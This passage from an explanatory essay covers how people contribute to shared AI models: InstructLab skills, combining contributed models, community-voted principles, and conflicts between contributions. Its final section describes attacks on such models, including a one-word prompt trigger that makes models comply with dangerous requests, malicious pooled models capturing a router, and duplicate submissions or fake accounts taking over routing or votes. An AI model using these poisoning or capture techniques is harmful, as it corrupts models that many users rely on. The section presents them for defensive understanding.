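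Reverting one update can make later ones work less well. A developer can subtract Δ₁ from W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, but the second person trained Δ₂ on a model that already contained Δ₁. Kandpal and colleagues note that small updates can perform poorly when combined with weights other than the ones they were trained with. Restoring an older version is safer but removes everything added since, as happened when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

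### Contributing examples to InstructLab

Most people cannot train a model with billions of weights. In May 2024, the software company Red Hat and its parent company, IBM, launched InstructLab so that people without the hardware or expertise could help improve open models such as IBM's Granite. RedMonk's *InstructLab* (2024) compares a contributed "skill" to a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. RedMonk is an analyst firm, and both companies are its clients.

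A skill consists of two short text files. One contains at least five questions with the desired answers, and the other lists sources. A sample skill in InstructLab's instructions teaches a model to rhyme, with questions such as "What are 5 words that rhyme with cat?" *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes the training method, in which another language model uses the contributed examples to write many more like them. The developer then trains the shared model in several phases, replaying earlier data.

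*Triaging contributions*, the project's guide for reviewers, sets out two stages of review. In the first, a reviewer checks that the examples are complete and looks for personal information, hateful content and answers that a chatbot obviously wrote. Reviewers can reject a skill if they can't confirm that the model lacks it. In the second, a smaller group of approvers makes the final decision, and anything related to safety must go to them. The guide includes a check that the examples lead to usable training data, but no check for whether a new skill damages an old one.

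InstructLab planned to retrain its models at least once a week, so that contributors would see the effect of their work within days. It published models, including a community version of Granite 3.0 from December 2024. In September 2025, InstructLab announced that it was splitting into separate tools, mainly for developers who want to tune their own models. The shared collection of skills has been read-only since that month. InstructLab gave easier maintenance as the reason, so the closure doesn't show that the contributions were bad. But people can no longer use InstructLab to improve a model that everyone shares.

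### Combining models that people have already trained

Contributors can also keep their own models and let software combine them. For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) contacted 236 researchers around the world and received 61 language models that academic labs had trained for their own purposes. They kept the 32 that did best on a general test. These models averaged about 5 billion parameters.

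The team tried 14 ways of combining the contributed models. Some route each question to the model that seems best suited to it, some have the models revise each other's answers, and others merge the models' weights. Because merging requires models with the same structure, the researchers first trained 32 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each to imitate one contributed model.

Across 15 tests in five areas, the best combinations scored 17% higher on average than Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the 32 models combined. Some combinations also solved over 15% of the problems that no individual model could solve. When the pool was fixed at eight models, the most varied pools scored about 14% higher than the least varied.

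Thirty crowdworkers compared the combined system with individual contributors' models without knowing which was which. They preferred the combined system 71% of the time and the individual model 11% of the time, and the rest were ties. Four contributors also judged the combined system on their own data and generally preferred it.

Those are good results for small models from different labs, but the comparison models date mostly from 2024, and much stronger ones exist now. Most of the tests also have right answers, so they measure how well the system pools knowledge, not how it treats people who disagree. One test came closer to measuring that by giving the models everyday situations and checking whether they could identify the relevant values and tell whether each was supported or opposed. The best combination scored 77%, while the large models scored at most 56%. Recognizing competing values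 is useful, but a model must still decide how to respond to them.

Contributors also participated less here than they do in open-source software. They agreed to let the researchers use their already released models, and the researchers assembled and ran everything themselves. Feng and colleagues say they didn't set up any form of collective governance.

### Contributing preferences and rules

People who have never trained a model can say how they want one to behave. An open pool of human feedback would let anyone add judgments or corrections and let any developer train on them. Shared datasets such as WildChat, PRISM and Community Alignment already provide parts of this pool.

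But these datasets are snapshots. Someone whose conversation is in WildChat has no simple way to find out which models were trained on it or to update a preference that has changed. A lasting pool would need to allow both. It would also need to record which judgments came from the same person, since developers can't otherwise tell noise from real disagreement. Linking judgments this way makes privacy harder to protect, because many judgments from one person can reveal who they are.

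The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) collects rules instead of judgments. CIP's *Community Models* describes a process in which members of a community propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Software then sorts members into groups whose members vote alike and keeps only the principles with high support in every group.

Suppose a community has one group of 80 people and another of 20. A principle with 95% support in the large group and 20% in the small one has 80% support overall but fails. A principle with 75% support in both groups could pass, although fewer people voted for it. The rule protects minorities whose votes form a distinct pattern. Like clustering by taste, it can miss people who vote like everyone else but have a need others don't share.

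CIP describes three communities that completed the process. Journalists in Sri Lanka wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted warnings about ethical problems and respect for the country's different cultures and religions. People returning to society after long prison sentences wanted the chatbot to refer them to a lawyer before referring them to a parole officer, since therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this.

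The chatbot checks a draft of each answer against the community's principles and revises it before the user sees it. This changes the answers but not the underlying model's weights, so one community's rules can't affect the answers another community gets. In an earlier project, CIP and the AI company Anthropic did change the weights of a version of Claude by fine-tuning it on principles that a representative sample of Americans had agreed on.

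After this work, the three communities hardly used their chatbots. CIP concluded that people who want something from a personal assistant can ask for it, and that shared rules are more useful where individuals can't change the system themselves. Its examples include a school district's tutoring software and a hospital's system for deciding which patients to treat first. Members found it easier to agree on principles such as "be fair" than to specify what the chatbot should do differently.

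### Where models differ from code

A programmer can usually read a patch and follow what it does, but nobody can do that with a million changed weights. Supporters of the comparison can fairly reply that nobody understands every effect of a change to a large program either, which is why software projects need tests. But when a test fails, a programmer can trace the failure to particular lines and fix them, while a developer who finds that a model has become too terse has no such lines to fix.

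InstructLab's approach avoids part of the problem because a reviewer can read five questions and answers, but not the resulting weights. Even readable data can have unpredictable effects, though. Training on a list of outdated bird names led a model to behave as though it were the 19th century, and a reviewer who saw only the list would have had little reason to expect that.

Changes that work separately can also fail together. In software, for example, one programmer may rename a function while another adds code that uses the old name. This should happen more often in a model because contributors can't confine their changes to separate files. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a test question 1.0 points above the wrong one, and each of two contributions reduces that lead by 0.6. With either contribution alone, the lead is 0.4 and the test passes. With both, if the effects add up,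 the wrong answer scores 0.2 points higher and the test fails.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Combining adapters caused little trouble in Stephan and colleagues' tests, but pooling ten people's data in He, Ribeiro and Khani's study erased some or all of the separate gains on three topics. Feng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how well a model performed alone and how much it added to a group. A maintainer who tests contributions only one at a time may therefore accept the wrong ones.

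Tests of a program usually give a clear pass or fail, while tests of a model's preferences are statistical. Detecting a fall in one group's win rate from 50% to 45% takes about 780 comparisons. A project that received 20 contributions a week and tested each separately would need 15,600 comparisons a week for that group alone. It could test all 20 together and, if the batch failed, split it in half repeatedly to find the cause. This takes far fewer comparisons when a single contribution caused the loss, but it may not find a cause when two contributions interact or many small losses add up.

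Software users can also protect themselves by *pinning* a version, which means keeping it until they have checked the next one. People who download a model's weights can do the same. Users of a hosted chatbot can't if the company replaces or removes the model, as ChatGPT's users found in August 2025. This difference comes from how companies distribute models, so they could reduce it by offering fixed versions for longer.

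### How far modular designs help

The strongest reply to these objections is to build models from separate parts. Raffel points out that if a model sends different inputs to different submodels, changes to two submodels don't conflict. Each contributor could then work on one submodel, test it, and remove it if necessary. Feng and colleagues also emphasize that a contributor can withdraw a model and the team can reassemble the system without it.

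But the parts still need something to connect them, such as a router. When a new model is added, the router may start sending it questions that another model used to answer well, so that model's users get different answers even though its weights haven't changed. Feng and colleagues found that routing didn't reliably improve as the pool of models grew, and sometimes got worse, because the best model became harder to pick out.

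The methods that did best in these experiments all changed the contributed models' weights, and they were not the ones a contributor could most easily withdraw from. *Model Swarms*, one of the top three, searches for better weights by repeatedly moving copies of the models toward combinations that score well. The result is a single model that costs about one seventy-sixth as much per question as Llama 3.1 405B. That model is no longer modular, so removing one contributor would mean running the search again without their model.

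Separate submodels don't resolve literal disagreements either. If one submodel gives short answers and another gives long ones, the router must still select one of them for a given question. It can satisfy both a user who wants short answers and one who wants long answers only if its input identifies who is asking, which raises the same difficulties as conditioning.

### When contributors disagree

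InstructLab's sample skill teaches that "poor" rhymes with "door". The words rhyme for many English speakers but not for others, including many Scots. If a Scottish contributor submitted a correction, the project's approvers would have to decide whose pronunciation the model should learn. The reviewers' guide explains how to reject a weak example but not how to choose between two good ones that conflict.

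Open-source maintainers also have to choose between users' conflicting preferences, and they often decide according to what the project is for. A model's developer could do the same by declaring that the model is for a particular region. Users who dislike a maintainer's decision can fork the project, which gives maintainers a reason to listen. Users of a hosted chatbot can switch to a competitor but can't take the model with them, so the company has less reason to compromise.

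Discussion is the best place to start because it may reveal that the two sides want compatible things. The Scottish contributor might be satisfied if the model asked about accents or gave rhymes that work in every accent. In other cases, the two sides may agree on a condition, such as giving short answers unless the user is studying. But discussion takes time and favors people who are confident and available. It also works better when people discuss specific answers they can all see, as in Botender, than when they discuss abstract principles.

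When discussion fails, a vote can settle what the default should be, though it can't make the losing side happy with the result. Someone must first decide who may vote, and if only contributors can, most users have no say. Feng and colleagues suggest that the contributed models could rank the options themselves, with the Borda count combining their rankings. That would be convenient, but a model trained to solve math problems may not reflect its contributor's views on other matters.

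CIP's rule lets any sufficiently distinct group block a principle. This protects minorities from principles they oppose, but the chatbot still has to respond when the community can't agree on one. It then uses the underlying model's default behavior, so the company that trained the model effectively decides how it responds.

A fork lets both sides have what they want. InstructLab's license lets anyone copy the collection of skills and add their own, although retraining may take substantial computing power, according to its instructions. An adapter is a fork that needs fewer resources because it leaves most of the model shared. The main drawback of forking is that each group then learns from fewer people. If a fork's members find a factual error, they have to send the correction back to the original project, where it may not fit. Forking is also impossible when everyone needs the same output,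 such as one hospital's order of treatment.

### Keeping out harmful contributions

A shared model needs protection from both deliberate and accidental damage by contributors. InstructLab relied mainly on people reading submissions, which should catch insults and private information but would be less likely to catch data that only looks harmless. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, one cheerful word in the prompt was enough to start a process that made models comply with dangerous requests. Projects therefore also need to test the trained model for safety after combining contributions.

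Feng and colleagues put two deliberately malicious models in a pool of eight. The accuracy of one routing method fell by as much as 73% because the router sent most questions to a malicious model. Methods that combined answers or weights from the whole pool lost much less accuracy. Averaging over many contributors dilutes an attacker's influence, just as it can dilute a minority's preferences.

This protection is weaker if one person can pose as many. Feng and colleagues found that someone who submitted many copies of the same model could take over a routing system completely. Fake accounts could also distort a vote. Under CIP's rule, they might not need a majority, because accounts that always voted together could look like a distinct group and veto principles that everyone else supported. Verifying identities can reduce this risk, but some contributors have good reasons to stay anonymous,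 such as worry that their parole officers will find out what they said.

Contributions can cause legal trouble too. RedMonk points out that software companies have decades of experience with code ownership, while a contribution to a model could contain almost any kind of material. For this reason, InstructLab required a list of sources, and reviewers could put a submission on hold for legal advice. If a problem were found only after training, the developer would have to retrain the model without the file, and users who had already downloaded the weights would still have the old version.
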